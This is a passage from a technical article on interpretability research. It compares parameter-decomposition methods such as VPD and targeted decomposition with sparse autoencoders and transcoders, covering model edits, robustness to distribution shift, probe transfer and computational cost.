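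### Making every emoticon look surprised

VPD's subcomponents allow a more specific kind of edit, because each has a read direction and a write direction that are part of the target model's weights. Bushnaq and colleagues tried such an edit on their 67-million-parameter model. They wanted the model to write "o" after the first character of any emoticon, such as the colon in ":)", to make a surprised face. Always putting "o" after a colon would ruin ordinary text, so the edit has to use the model's own recognition of when a colon begins an emoticon.

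They found six subcomponents in layer 2's second MLP matrix that respond to the first characters of emoticons and hardly at all elsewhere, even to the same characters in other contexts. They picked one, 2.mlp.down:2359. Its read vector V stayed the same, and they replaced its write vector U with

−α·u_o / ‖u_o‖

Here u_o is the direction that the model's final matrix uses to score the token "o", so adding to the residual stream along u_o makes "o" more likely. Dividing by the length ‖u_o‖ leaves only the direction, and α sets the strength. The minus sign is needed because this subcomponent's read activation, the dot product of V with its input, is negative on emoticons.

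With α = 3 and a read activation of −2, the new write vector adds (−3) × (−2) = 6 units along the "o" direction. The subcomponent's old contribution, −2U, disappears. With a read activation of 0, the subcomponent wrote nothing before the edit and writes nothing after it, so the output doesn't change. A small activation of 0.1 on some unrelated token would subtract 0.3 units, which is one way for off-target effects to arise. Another is that the model's last layer comes after the edit and may react to the new signal. (The formula replaces U, although the captions to the paper's figures describe the edit as adding to it.)

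For comparison, the researchers trained LoRA adapters on the same matrix, using either 10 or 947 examples. Each example contained a token on which the subcomponent was causally important, plus the 20 tokens on either side. Training rewarded the adapter for predicting "o" after that token and penalised it for changing the model's predictions on the others. They then measured off-target effects in two ways, both using KL divergence from the original model:

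| Where they measured the change | Adapters trained on 10 examples | Adapters trained on 947 examples |
|---|---|---|
| The 20 tokens on either side of a target | Better than the hand edit | Better than the hand edit |
| All tokens in the dataset where the subcomponent is unimportant | Worse than the hand edit | Better than the hand edit |

These results compare the whole trade-off between the probability of "o" and the off-target change, across a range of edit strengths and training penalties.

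Ordinary training beat the hand edit when given enough examples. With only ten, the LoRA adapters did well near emoticons, where they had trained, but changed more elsewhere. The hand edit needs no further training once the model has been decomposed. The adapters also relied on the decomposition, because the researchers used the subcomponent's causal importance to find the training examples.

Bushnaq and colleagues describe the work as very preliminary and call the example "cherry picked", because they knew the model had a few subcomponents devoted to emoticons. The test is also narrow because it counts success only on tokens where the chosen subcomponent is active, so an emoticon that the subcomponent misses wouldn't count against the edit.

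The edit is also limited evidence about the decomposition. It discards the original write vector, so it mainly tests whether V can pick out emoticons. Any other direction that picked them out equally well could have been used to produce the same new output. As with ROME, a successful edit doesn't show that the model originally used the subcomponent to choose its emoticons.

The researchers suggest combining the two methods by training an adapter whose read or write directions must come from chosen subcomponents. This might keep most of LoRA's performance while letting a person see what the training changed.

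### Removing German with one number

In August 2026, a Goodfire researcher tested a different kind of edit in the hackathon project mentioned earlier. It kept a subcomponent's read and write directions and changed only its strength. If m is the new strength, the weight matrix becomes

W′ = W + (m − 1)·UVᵀ

Setting m = 1 leaves the subcomponent unchanged, m = 0 removes it, and m = −1 reverses its output. The aim was to ruin the 67-million-parameter model's predictions on German text while preserving its predictions on English. Training adjusted m to raise the loss on German to the level of uniform guessing, with a penalty for changing the model's predictions on English.

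The first attempt adjusted 16 subcomponents. It worked with less German text than LoRA needed, but it usually damaged French, Spanish and Italian too, probably because few of the subcomponents were specific to German. Of their automatic labels, 13 described foreign text in general and only one mentioned German alone. The researcher kept only that subcomponent, which is in layer 3's value matrix, and trained a single number, its strength.

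Adjusting the subcomponent's strength, m, worked better. Four tokens of German text were enough to reduce the model's German predictions to guessing while raising its loss on English by less than 0.1. Rank-1 LoRA adapters on all 24 matrices, with about 55,000 trainable parameters in total, needed 32 tokens for the same result, as did rank-4 adapters. The best solution made m negative, which reversed the subcomponent's effect instead of just removing it. VPD trains its subcomponents to withstand strengths between 0 and 1, so it doesn't guarantee that a negative strength will be safe on other inputs.

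The experiment also unintentionally tested how each method affects abilities that training doesn't protect, because the text used to protect other abilities was all in English. The LoRA adapters often severely damaged the model's French, Spanish and Italian. The single-number edit barely affected French and Spanish but still harmed Italian. The edited subcomponent seemed to respond to Italian as well, so its label was wrong or at least incomplete. Editing a model based on such labels can therefore cause unexpected damage.

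A control experiment restricted a rank-1 adapter to the same value matrix. This adapter needed less German text than the adapters spread over all 24 matrices, but more than the single number did, and it still did a lot of damage to the other three languages. Choosing the right matrix therefore explains only part of the advantage. The subcomponent's particular directions seem to matter too, which is better evidence for the decomposition than the emoticon edit gives.

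The comparison of four tokens with 32 makes VPD look better than it should, as the researcher acknowledges, because the decomposition and its labels had already used plenty of German text. LoRA matched and then outperformed the 16-subcomponent version as the amount of German text grew. The model also hasn't really forgotten German, since its other weights are unchanged and setting m back to 1 would restore the ability completely. Gur-Arieh and colleagues' retraining test would be a sensible next step.

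A reader asked whether an SAE could have done the same thing. The researcher hadn't tried it and wasn't sure what the equivalent edit would be, since SAE directions aren't directions in weight space. A constant steering vector would be a poor match because it would also act on text with no German in it. A fairer comparison would multiply a German latent by m at run time. This adds (m − 1)·a·w to the activation, where a is the latent's value and w is its decoder direction, so it has no effect when a is 0. That would directly compare the precision of the two approaches, even though only one changes the weights. As of October 2026, nobody appears to have published this comparison for the 67-million-parameter model. VPD makes some permanent edits easier to specify, but its edits have been compared only with LoRA, not with the best edits that an SAE or transcoder allows.

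## Do the explanations hold on new kinds of input?

Researchers fit a decomposition to a finite sample of text, but they usually want it to explain what the model does on other text too. Some of that text will be of a different kind, such as a language missing from the sample. Statisticians call this a distribution shift. Bushnaq and colleagues expect activation-based methods to have trouble here because of their different functional form.

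### How each approach can go wrong

Suppose a layer computes ReLU(x), and x is positive in every example a researcher collects. Replacing the layer with y = x fits those examples perfectly, but at x = −2 the replacement returns −2 while the layer returns 0. Collecting more examples with positive x would not reveal this difference. Parameter decomposition keeps the layer's weight and ReLU, so it gives 0 at x = −2 regardless of which examples were collected.

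However, parameter decomposition must also learn from data which parts matter. Take the earlier matrix W, with rows (2, 0) and (0, 1), and its parts A and B. If the second entry of every training input is 0, B returns (0, 0) on all of them, and training gives B an importance of 0 every time. On the new input (0, 1), W returns (0, 1), all of it from B. If the importance predictor still rates B at 0, a network that keeps only the parts rated important returns (0, 0). The account of which parts matter is then wrong, even though A and B still sum exactly to W.

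A simple predictor shows how this could happen. Let B's predicted importance be w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + b, with negative results set to 0 and results above 1 set to 1. Because x₂ is always 0 in training, w₂ has no effect on the loss, and gradient training leaves it at its random starting value. If training ends with w₁ = 0 and b = −1, and w₂ started at 0.3, the prediction for (0, 1) is −0.7, which becomes 0. If w₂ had started at 2, the prediction would have been 1, which is correct only because of the random starting value. VPD's predictor is a large transformer with its own functional form, so distribution shift can affect it in much the same way as it affects a transcoder.

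The split can also be wrong. Let A′ have rows (2, 10) and (0, 0), and let B′ have rows (0, −10) and (0, 1). Both have rank 1, and they sum to W. On (1, 0), A′ returns (2, 0) and B′ returns (0, 0), just as A and B do, so none of VPD's losses is lower for A and B on this training data. On (0, 1), A′ returns (10, 0) and B′ returns (−10, 1), so both are necessary, although the better split into A and B would need only B.

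Once researchers have the new input, they can easily detect these errors by comparing the transcoder's output with the MLP's, or the masked network's output with the full network's. VPD users can then ignore the predictor and search directly for the parts that the new input needs, as Bushnaq and colleagues did for the closing bracket. This search corrects the importances but not a bad split. These checks can't help with inputs that nobody has tried yet.

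### New text of the same kind

New text that resembles the old is the easiest case, and for SAEs the upper limit that Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal derive for the target model's expected loss puts a guarantee on it. They run the SAE on a calibration sample and list every latent that ranks among the 64 largest at least once, then measure the terms of the limit on a second sample. For Llama-3-8B, the limit in bits is

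loss with only the listed latents + average change in loss from the full SAE + 16.97 × share of sequences needing an unlisted latent + an allowance for sampling error

The number 16.97 is the most that the loss on one sequence can vary. (To make such a maximum exist, Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal average every prediction with uniform guessing.)

With an SAE near the end of the model and 10,000 short sequences of English web text, the four terms are about 6.21, 0.92, 0.05 and 0.75 bits, which add up to a limit of 7.9 bits. The target model's measured loss is 5.3 bits, and uniform guessing would give a loss of 17.0 bits.

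With a calibration sample of 280,000 tokens, 24.7% of the new sequences needed an unlisted latent, which alone added 4.2 bits to the limit. With 2.24 million tokens, only 0.3% did. So for text of one kind, a large enough sample can include almost every latent that later text will need.

The method gave a useful limit only in the second half of Llama-3-8B. At layers 4, 8, 12 and 16, the limit would stay above uniform guessing however much text the researchers used. With the SAE at layer 4, the model's top prediction matched the original's on 0.8% of tokens, compared with 67% at layer 30. Part of this failure may come from the test, which keeps the 64 largest latents even if the SAE was trained under a different rule. In GPT-2 Small, the choice of layer mattered much less.

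The guarantee applies only if new sequences come from the same distribution as the second sample. Someone who moved from English web pages to French or computer code would have to measure everything again. If half of the new sequences needed unlisted latents, that term would rise to about 8.5 bits, and the English measurements would not show the increase.

### The same meaning in different words

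Even paraphrasing, a very mild change to the input, affects some SAE latents. In *Active Budget Can Kill Sensitivity*, Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) measured how often a latent that is active on a text stays active when the text is reworded. They used TopK SAEs, mainly on GPT-2.

Common latents, those active on at least half of the inputs, stayed active after 96–100% of rewordings. Rare latents, active on 0.5–5% of inputs, were much less reliable. When k, the number of latents the SAE allows to be active, rose from 32 to 128, the average share of rare latents that stayed active fell from 64.5% to 49.7%. Changing the total number of latents had little effect.

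The cause seems to be the cutoff in TopK. Suppose k is 2 and the three highest scores are 5.00, 3.01 and 3.00. If rewording the input lowers the second score by 0.02, the third latent replaces the second, even though the activation has hardly changed. The measurements fit this explanation. Latents closest to the cutoff dropped out 94.1% of the time, compared with 0.6% for those farthest above it.

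Raising k also reduced the reconstruction error, so someone who judged these SAEs by reconstruction alone would have picked the ones with the least stable rare latents. Huang and colleagues partly fixed this by adding a training term that keeps active latents ranked above their closest competitors when the input is reworded. The share of rare latents that stayed active rose by 8.8 percentage points. Some of the remaining deactivations may be correct, since a latent that represents a particular word should turn off when that word changes.

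### Probes on unfamiliar data

Most studies of larger shifts in input use probes, small classifiers that detect a property of the text from a model's activations. If SAE latents correspond to the model's real concepts, a probe that uses a few of them might rely less on patterns specific to its training data and so transfer better to new kinds of input.

Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, tested this on Gemma-2-9B. Their baseline probe used logistic regression, a standard linear classifier, on the raw activations. Their SAE probes used logistic regression on only the latents whose average values differed most between the two classes. For eight tasks, they trained both kinds of probe on ordinary data and tested them on 300 examples of a different kind. They changed the language of the text in three tasks, altered the spelling of names or replaced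 historical figures with cartoon characters in three others, and used deliberately difficult versions of standard language tests in the last two.

The SAE probes often transferred worse than the baseline. The shift doesn't explain all of that gap, because SAE probes already did slightly worse on ordinary data. Across 113 datasets, they beat the baselines on only 2.2%.

Kantamneni and colleagues then tested one possible cause of the drop, that the probes relied on irrelevant latents. For three of the tasks, they had a language model rank the latents by relevance and discarded the low-ranked ones. This improved two of the probes, but the gains were small compared with the performance lost under the shift.

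The other possibility was that the relevant latents themselves didn't transfer, and the researchers found a clear case of this. One task was to detect the phrase "living room", and the best latent was labeled "mentions of living rooms". Its AUC was 0.99 on English text and 0.64 on French. AUC is the probability that a classifier ranks a random positive example above a random negative one, so guessing scores 0.5. When the researchers translated the phrase into 15 languages, the latent responded most strongly to the English version and not at all to the French.

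The "living room" label was accurate on the text it was based on but wrong elsewhere, because it was too broad. The SAE may still describe the model's activations on French text correctly, since it may have another latent for the French phrase. Labels for weight parts can fail too. The label "German" was too narrow for one subcomponent, because editing that subcomponent also damaged the model's Italian.

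Google DeepMind's interpretability team also reported negative results in 2025. In *Negative Results for SAEs on Downstream Tasks*, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues trained probes to detect harmful intent in users' prompts, then tested them on new jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safety training. SAE probes did worse than ordinary linear probes. Partly because of this result, the team made fundamental SAE research a lower priority.

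### What do the probe results say about SAEs?

In a discussion of the DeepMind work, the interpretability researcher Sam Marks argued that even if an SAE split every activation completely into concepts that people understand, a classifier restricted to a few of those concepts might not transfer better than one that uses the whole activation. On this view, the experiments tested whether classifiers should depend on few concepts, not whether the SAE found the right ones. Marks thought a fairer test would have a person read the latents and choose which ones the classifier may use.

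A researcher who had worked on the experiments replied that a small gap would have been acceptable, but that a large one suggested the SAEs had failed to find the right concepts. The researcher acknowledged that the model might not represent harmful intent as a single concept.

Another reader went further and suggested that the model might have its own concept that agrees with the human idea of harm 98% of the time. An SAE that found this concept would be right about the model, but a probe built on it would score worse against human labels. The reader suggested predicting the model's behaviour instead, such as whether it will refuse a request. That would be closer to the purpose of an explanation, which should predict what the model does, including its mistakes.

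This criticism applies less to the "living room" latent. The researchers looked directly at when it responds, and a user who trusted its label would have made a false prediction.

Other results are positive. Kantamneni and colleagues found a latent that responds to ungrammatical sentences, and used it on CoLA, a standard dataset of sentences labelled as grammatical or not. Three language models rejudged 1,000 of the sentences, and their majority verdict differed from 25% of the labels. On these mislabelled sentences, the single latent matched the new verdicts more often than a probe with 128 latents did, and that probe did considerably better than logistic regression on raw activations. So the latent had transferred from faulty labels to better ones. But all three methods had about the same overall accuracy, so the latent was probably a little worse on the correctly labelled sentences. The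 sentences were also all of the same kind.

Kantamneni and colleagues also mention work by Gallifant and colleagues, whose SAE probes beat the baselines on safety-related datasets. Those probes used every token of the text, while the baselines used only one. When Kantamneni and colleagues let the baseline use every token in their own experiments, more than half of the SAE probes' wins disappeared.

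### How much does the training text matter?

In *FaithfulSAE*, Cho, Oh and colleagues (2025) suspected that SAEs are unreliable partly because researchers train them on text that the target model doesn't handle well. So they had each model generate the text used to train its SAE, starting from only the marker for the beginning of a document.

To measure reliability, they trained two SAEs from different random starting points, paired up their latents, and counted the pairs with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. They compared the models' own text with three collections of instructions and answers, which the models had not been trained to follow:

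| Training text | Shared latents, Pythia 1.4B | Shared latents, Pythia 2.8B |
|---|---|---|
| The model's own text | 71.5% | 29.1% |
| Alpaca | 71.4% | 22.3% |
| Open-Instruct | 71.3% | 22.1% |
| FLAN | 61.1% | 12.8% |

The choice of text clearly matters for the larger model, but only FLAN stands out for the smaller one. Even training the SAE for Pythia 2.8B on text generated by Pythia 1.4B, a model from the same family, lowered the share from 29.1% to 22.9%.

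Training on the model's own text lost its advantage when compared with training on ordinary web text. In four of the five models that Cho and colleagues tested, SAEs trained on the model's own text shared fewer latents between training runs than SAEs trained on either of two web collections. They think web text is varied enough to cover what these models can do. This is mildly reassuring for the many SAEs trained on web text, but agreement between two runs on the same data isn't evidence that either SAE will work on different data.

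Cho and colleagues tested that more directly by inserting their SAEs into the target models and measuring the loss on five collections of text, including children's stories. They report that the effect varied more across collections for SAEs trained on web text than for SAEs trained on the model's own text. On this measure, training on the model's own text did seem to help.

### Can explanations of single inputs be combined?

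Parameter decomposition's claimed advantage on new kinds of input is supported by argument but has not been measured. VPD's figures under masks and attacks come from held-out text, with no deliberate change of subject or language. In the head-to-head tests where transcoders failed outside their training conditions, the researchers had changed the activations each transcoder received but not the kind of text.

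Besides functional form, the argument relies on Bushnaq and colleagues' hope that explanations of single inputs will combine into explanations of many. If unneeded parts can be removed in any combination, keeping only the parts from two explanations should still give the right output on both inputs.

A alone explains W's output on the input (1, 0), and B alone explains its output on (0, 1). The researcher studied only these two inputs, but A and B together also give the right output on every other input, including (1, 1) and (5, −3).

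Combining explanations in a real network requires a robust decomposition, and VPD's may not be robust enough. It also requires correct importances, and the predictor may get these wrong on unfamiliar text.

Even with perfect robustness and perfect importances, the combined set may leave out something that a new input needs. Suppose a neuron computes ReLU(2x₁ − 3x₂), where x₁ and x₂ are now the two entries of one input. Split its weights into a part F that contributes 2x₁ and a part G that contributes −3x₂:

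| Input | Neuron's output | Parts needed | Output with F alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 2 | F | 2 |
| (0, 1) | 0 | none | 0 |
| (1, 1) | 0 | G | 2 |

On (0, 1), G lowers the neuron's input to −3, but the output would be 0 without G, so G isn't needed. The explanations of the first two inputs are both correct, and combining them gives F alone. On (1, 1), F alone returns 2, but the right answer is 0. G matters only when both entries are active, and the earlier inputs had activated them only one at a time.

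A researcher would therefore have to keep adding explanations until new inputs required no new parts. Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal's list of SAE latents has the same limitation. Their results suggest that such a list can become nearly complete for one kind of text, but the researcher would have to check again for another kind. The parts of a weight matrix could also behave differently from SAE latents.

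This also affects a proposal from Bushnaq and colleagues to decompose a model using only a chosen subset of its data, such as the texts relevant to one behaviour. They note that this would not find all of the model's subcomponents but might be more practical for a narrow investigation. It would also recreate the situation in which B never looks important, so its explanations would be most reliable on text like the chosen subset.

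## What does each approach cost, and how far has it scaled?

The proposal to decompose a model using only a subset of its data is partly meant to reduce computation. Decomposing all of a small model's weights already takes a lot of computation, and many models that people want to understand are hundreds of times larger.

### The largest models so far

Activation-based methods reached large models early. In 2024, OpenAI researchers trained an SAE with 16 million latents on one layer of GPT-4. Bushnaq and colleagues use this example for comparison with VPD. In 2025, Ameisen and colleagues replaced every MLP in Claude 3.5 Haiku with a cross-layer transcoder.

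Outside researchers can now use large public collections of transcoders. Google DeepMind released one, Gemma Scope 2, for its Gemma 3 models in 2025. Shabalin and Piotrowski included it in their study, which used Gemma 3 models with up to 27 billion parameters. They also list public transcoders for Qwen 3 models with up to 14 billion parameters. The Qwen 3 transcoders described in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) have 163,840 latents each.

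Using a public decomposition takes much less compute than training one. In *Sparse Autoencoders Are a Shared Coordinate System for Symbolic Matching* (2026), a single 48-gigabyte GPU was enough to run Gemma-2-9B together with the encoder of an SAE with 131,072 latents. The encoder took up about 0.9 gigabytes.

A decomposition of a large model may cover only a few of its layers. The GPT-4 SAE covered one layer, and the residual-stream SAEs that Google DeepMind released for Gemma-2-27B cover three of its 46 layers.

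Parameter methods have handled much smaller models than activation methods have. APD and SPD worked on toy networks in 2025, and VPD reached a language model with 67 million parameters in April 2026. Two later papers studied larger models. *Targeted Recovery of Weight-Space Mechanisms From Neural Networks* (Vigouroux and Sharkey, 2026) uses a 12-layer model with 85 million parameters outside its embeddings, about three times as many as VPD's target has, but looks only for the mechanisms behind two short prompts. *Weights Read and Write Features* (Cao, Pruinelli and Thai, 2026) decomposes all 72 attention and MLP matrices of GPT-2 small, plus single matrices in models with up to 8 billion parameters, but does not require the parts to sum to the weights. As of October 2026, VPD's target appears to be the largest language model that anyone has fully decomposed under VPD's requirements.

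### What a VPD run costs

The main VPD run used about 13 billion tokens, a quarter of the 52 billion that Bushnaq and colleagues used to train the target model (100,000 batches of 1,024 sequences, each 512 tokens long). But VPD uses far more computation per token.

Much of this work goes into predicting causal importance. The predictor has about 540 million parameters, with about 403 million in its eight layers (each 2,048 numbers wide), 57 million in its input matrix, and 80 million in its output matrix.

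Testing the predictions takes four more forward passes through the masked model at every training step, each followed by a backward pass. One uses random masks and the other three are for the adversary. The adversary also stores a separate value for each subcomponent at each position in the batch. With 64 sequences of 512 tokens and 38,912 subcomponents, that is about 1.3 billion values, 19 times the number of parameters in the target model.

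Vigouroux and Sharkey estimate computation by counting the arithmetic in matrix products and treating a backward pass as twice the cost of a forward pass. Applying their rule to the published dimensions gives these rough figures:

| Training run | Tokens | Parameters trained | Arithmetic operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target model | 52 billion | 67 million | 2 × 10¹⁹ |
| VPD | 13 billion | 660 million | 1 × 10²⁰ |
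| Four per-layer transcoders, 32,000 latents each | 0.5 billion | 200 million | 7 × 10¹⁷ |

By this estimate, VPD took over four times as much computation as training the target model, and roughly 150 times as much as a set of transcoders. The transcoders replaced only the MLPs, which is a smaller task, but that explains little of the gap.

The VPD run was still small in absolute terms. A GPU that sustained 200 trillion operations per second would finish it in under six days. But if decomposing a model always took four times as much computation as training it, few organisations could afford to decompose a leading commercial model. Nobody has measured whether the ratio stays the same for larger models. Bushnaq and colleagues expect larger models to need a larger importance predictor, and deeper ones may need more adversarial steps. However, a decomposition might not need the same fraction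 of the training text.

The estimate also covers only one successful run. Bushnaq and colleagues list six settings that usually need adjusting for a new model:

- the weight on importance minimality;
- the learning rate;
- the adversary's learning rate;
- the weight on frequency minimality;
- the number of subcomponents;
- the weight on the remainder Δ.

The first three usually take the most work. If the importance penalty is too strong, the decomposition collapses and reconstructs the model badly, and if it is too weak, too many subcomponents stay active. L0 starts high and falls throughout training, so a researcher can't easily use it to judge a setting early in a run. With TopK or BatchTopK transcoders, the researcher chooses the number of active latents directly.

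### Training one layer at a time

Transcoders need less compute largely because their training makes little use of the target model. Running the unmodified model once provides the MLP inputs and outputs needed to train per-layer transcoders for every layer. Researchers don't have to backpropagate through the target model, and they can train transcoders for different layers on different machines and skip layers that don't interest them.

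VPD can't work this way, because it counts a part as unnecessary only if removing it leaves the model's *final* output unchanged. To test a part in the first layer, VPD has to run all the later layers and then send gradients back through them, even if the researcher is decomposing only one matrix.

When layers are trained separately, their errors add up. In the head-to-head tests, replacing all four MLPs with separately trained transcoders did several times as much harm as replacing one. Deeper models have more layers where errors can accumulate. If each of 46 layers added 0.05 to the loss and these increases simply summed, the loss would rise by 2.3, making the typical probability of the correct token ten times smaller.

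Training the layers together in a cross-layer transcoder can reduce these errors, but the number of decoders then grows roughly with the square of the depth. Gemma 2 2B has 26 layers, so its cross-layer transcoder needs 351 decoders instead of 26. This may be why the public cross-layer transcoders that Shabalin and Piotrowski list are for models of only 1 and 2 billion parameters.

### Can weight parts be trained locally too?

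Cao and colleagues tried to bring local training to parameter decomposition. Their method, ASPD (activation-supported parameter decomposition), trains a sparse encoder on the residual stream. Each latent helps rebuild the residual stream, as an SAE latent does, and also switches one rank-1 matrix on or off. The active matrices must together reproduce the output of the weight matrix being studied, so training doesn't involve any later layers.

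To compare methods, Cao and colleagues decomposed one matrix in each of three models, using 2 billion tokens each time. They included a transcoder trained on the same single matrix. The table gives intruder-detection scores, for which guessing would score 0.20:

| Method | GPT-2 small | Gemma-2-2B | Qwen-3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| ASPD | 0.68 | 0.62 | 0.57 |
| Transcoder | 0.54 | 0.29 | 0.60 |
| VPD | 0.37 | 0.20 | 0.22 |

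VPD's parts were recognised no more often than chance in Gemma and barely more often than chance in Qwen. Ignoring low importances, which had improved VPD's results in its developers' own test, didn't solve the problem.

This is the only published evidence about VPD on models of this size, and it is discouraging, but it comes from the developers of a competing method. Cao and colleagues used the same loss weights for VPD on all three models, although VPD's developers say that the importance weight in particular often needs tuning. They also tested a version that adjusted the sparsity pressure automatically, and report that it didn't change their conclusions. The results suggest that VPD doesn't transfer easily to larger models, but they don't rule out that a well-tuned run would succeed.

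Local training alone doesn't explain ASPD's success either. When Cao and colleagues added the local loss to VPD, its scores rose only to 0.43, 0.25 and 0.24.

ASPD also lacks much of what distinguishes parameter decomposition. Its parts don't have to sum to the weights, and training doesn't test whether inactive parts can be removed in any combination. Cao and colleagues show that a transcoder is a special case of their formulation. Like a transcoder, ASPD can't distinguish two matrices that give the same outputs on the training text.

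Still, the parts can be useful for editing. Cao and colleagues chose features from a separately trained SAE, then subtracted from the weights the parts that most affected those features. When they targeted a single feature in Qwen, this edit was 6.7 times as selective as subtracting random parts, while the same edit with VPD's parts was no more selective than random. In Gemma, the transcoder's parts gave the most selective edits, though the margins of error for ASPD and the transcoder overlapped.

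### Decomposing only what matters for some texts

Vigouroux and Sharkey's targeted parameter decomposition (tPD) saves computation by finding only the parts that a model needs for a chosen set of texts, called the target data. Like VPD, it requires that unneeded parts be removable. One of the two researchers also worked on VPD, so the results are not fully independent of the original team.

Running an ordinary parameter decomposition on the target data alone doesn't work well. If every target input is (1, 0), the part A′ from the previous section, with rows (2, 10) and (0, 0), is as good as A, because its error appears only on other inputs.

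tPD therefore trains on two streams of text, the target data and a sample of general text. It also changes the role of the remainder Δ. VPD keeps Δ small, while tPD makes it a high-rank catch-all part that can hold every mechanism the target data doesn't use.

On target data, an adversary can remove any amount of Δ, so the subcomponents have to produce the right output without it. On general text, Δ is always fully on. The importance penalty applies to both kinds of data, which tends to lower the importance of subcomponents on general text unless they are useful there.

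With W, this is enough to choose A over A′. Suppose the general text includes the input (0, 1), for which the correct output is (0, 1):

- If the subcomponent is A′, then Δ has rows (0, −10) and (0, 1) and returns (−10, 1). A′ has to be fully on to cancel the −10, so it incurs a penalty on an input it should have nothing to do with.
- If the subcomponent is A, then Δ equals B and returns (0, 1) without any help. A can have an importance of 0.

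Vigouroux and Sharkey first tested tPD on a toy network with 100 known mechanisms in one of its matrices. When they targeted three input features, tPD found exactly the three mechanisms responsible. It needed about 500 training steps and worked with as few as five subcomponent slots, while a full decomposition needed 2,500 steps and at least 100 slots.

The researchers then ran tPD on VPD's 67-million-parameter model, targeting only two prompts, "import numpy as" and "import pandas as", which Python programmers almost always continue with "np" and "pd". tPD found 77 subcomponents. When the researchers ran it on each prompt separately, 69 of the 77 had a close match in at least one run. Of these, 32 seemed to serve both prompts, 18 only the first and 19 only the second. Two runs from different random starting points also agreed well, especially on read directions.

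In the 12-layer model, tPD found 248 subcomponents for the same prompts. Removing the ones specific to either prompt erased that completion, with a KL divergence below 0.01 on other text. Removing subcomponents from a decomposition trained on the two prompts alone had heavy side effects. The researchers also swapped the write directions of two pairs of subcomponents, after which the model completed "import numpy as" with "pd" and "import pandas as" with "np". They tried the swap on only these two pairs, so they didn't select the best result from many attempts. But these completions are short and tied to specific words, which makes them easier to edit than most knowledge.

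### A submodel for CSS

The broadest test targeted everything the 67-million-parameter model does with CSS, the language that sets the appearance of web pages. Vigouroux and Sharkey removed the comments from the CSS files so that tPD wouldn't pick up mechanisms for English.

They estimate that the run took about 7% of the computation of the full VPD decomposition. Its published settings show where the savings came from:

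| | Full VPD | CSS only |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens, counting both streams | 13 billion | 3.3 billion |
| Subcomponent slots | 38,912 | 6,584 |
| Parameters in the importance predictor | about 540 million | about 52 million |

If each tPD run costs 7% as much as a full decomposition, 14 runs would cost about as much as one full decomposition. tPD therefore saves money on a narrow question, but it isn't obviously a cheaper way to explain a whole model.

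The run found 1,638 subcomponents, with an L0 of 89.6 on CSS. Their average KL divergence under attack was 0.45, which Vigouroux and Sharkey describe as better than the full decomposition. Bushnaq and colleagues report 0.93 for the full decomposition in their standard evaluation, but that evaluation covered all kinds of text, and CSS is probably easier because it is repetitive.

Vigouroux and Sharkey next ran a model made only of the 1,638 subcomponents. Its KL divergence from the original was about 0.6 on CSS and at least 2 on every other language they tried. It tended to predict "the" repeatedly on English text and "count" on Python. The gap between CSS and the other languages is good evidence that the subcomponents are specific to CSS. But the submodel is only a rough copy even on CSS, since a divergence of 0.6 is about as large as the change from a 50–50 split between two tokens to 92–8.

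Keeping these subcomponents isolates CSS fairly well, but deleting them all would also affect other text, because many of them are active there too. The researchers therefore looked for subcomponents that were often active on CSS and rarely on anything else. One helps predict units such as "px" after a number. Another responds to indentation in CSS but not in Python, so it must depend on more than the spaces. Removing either one made predictions on CSS worse and left predictions on other languages almost unchanged.

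### What targeted decomposition leaves out

Everything that the target data doesn't use stays unexplained in Δ. The subcomponents that tPD does find may also differ from those in a full decomposition. If two mechanisms in the same matrix are always active together in the same proportion on the target data, tPD can merge them into one rank-1 subcomponent. This probably happened with the Python prompts, which activate 1,708 subcomponents in the full decomposition but produced only 77 in the targeted one.

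tPD can also find only a slice of a larger mechanism. In one toy network, a rank-2 matrix passes a plane's worth of information through unchanged. With one input feature as the target, tPD found a rank-1 part that passed on only that feature. With three features, it recovered the whole matrix. The researcher's choice of target data therefore affects how finely tPD divides the mechanisms as well as which ones it finds.

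Backup mechanisms are a more serious problem. If a model can produce the same answer in two ways, the importance penalty favours keeping only one of them. tPD then leaves the other in Δ, so deleting the subcomponents to erase a fact might not remove it from the model.

Vigouroux and Sharkey tested whether tPD misses backup mechanisms by removing subcomponents one at a time, both from the full model and from a model with only the active subcomponents. If a removal does much more harm in the reduced model, something left out of that model was probably compensating in the full one. As a check, they trained a toy network to copy a number using either of two attention layers, by randomly switching off one or the other during training, and tPD missed many of the duplicate mechanisms. In the 12-layer model, the removal test found no sign of missed backups for the Python prompts, but some preliminary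 evidence of them for CSS. The test is conclusive for only a small fraction of subcomponents, so it can't rule out missed backups elsewhere. Missed backups are also an unsolved problem for full parameter decomposition, since its penalty also favours keeping as few parts as possible.
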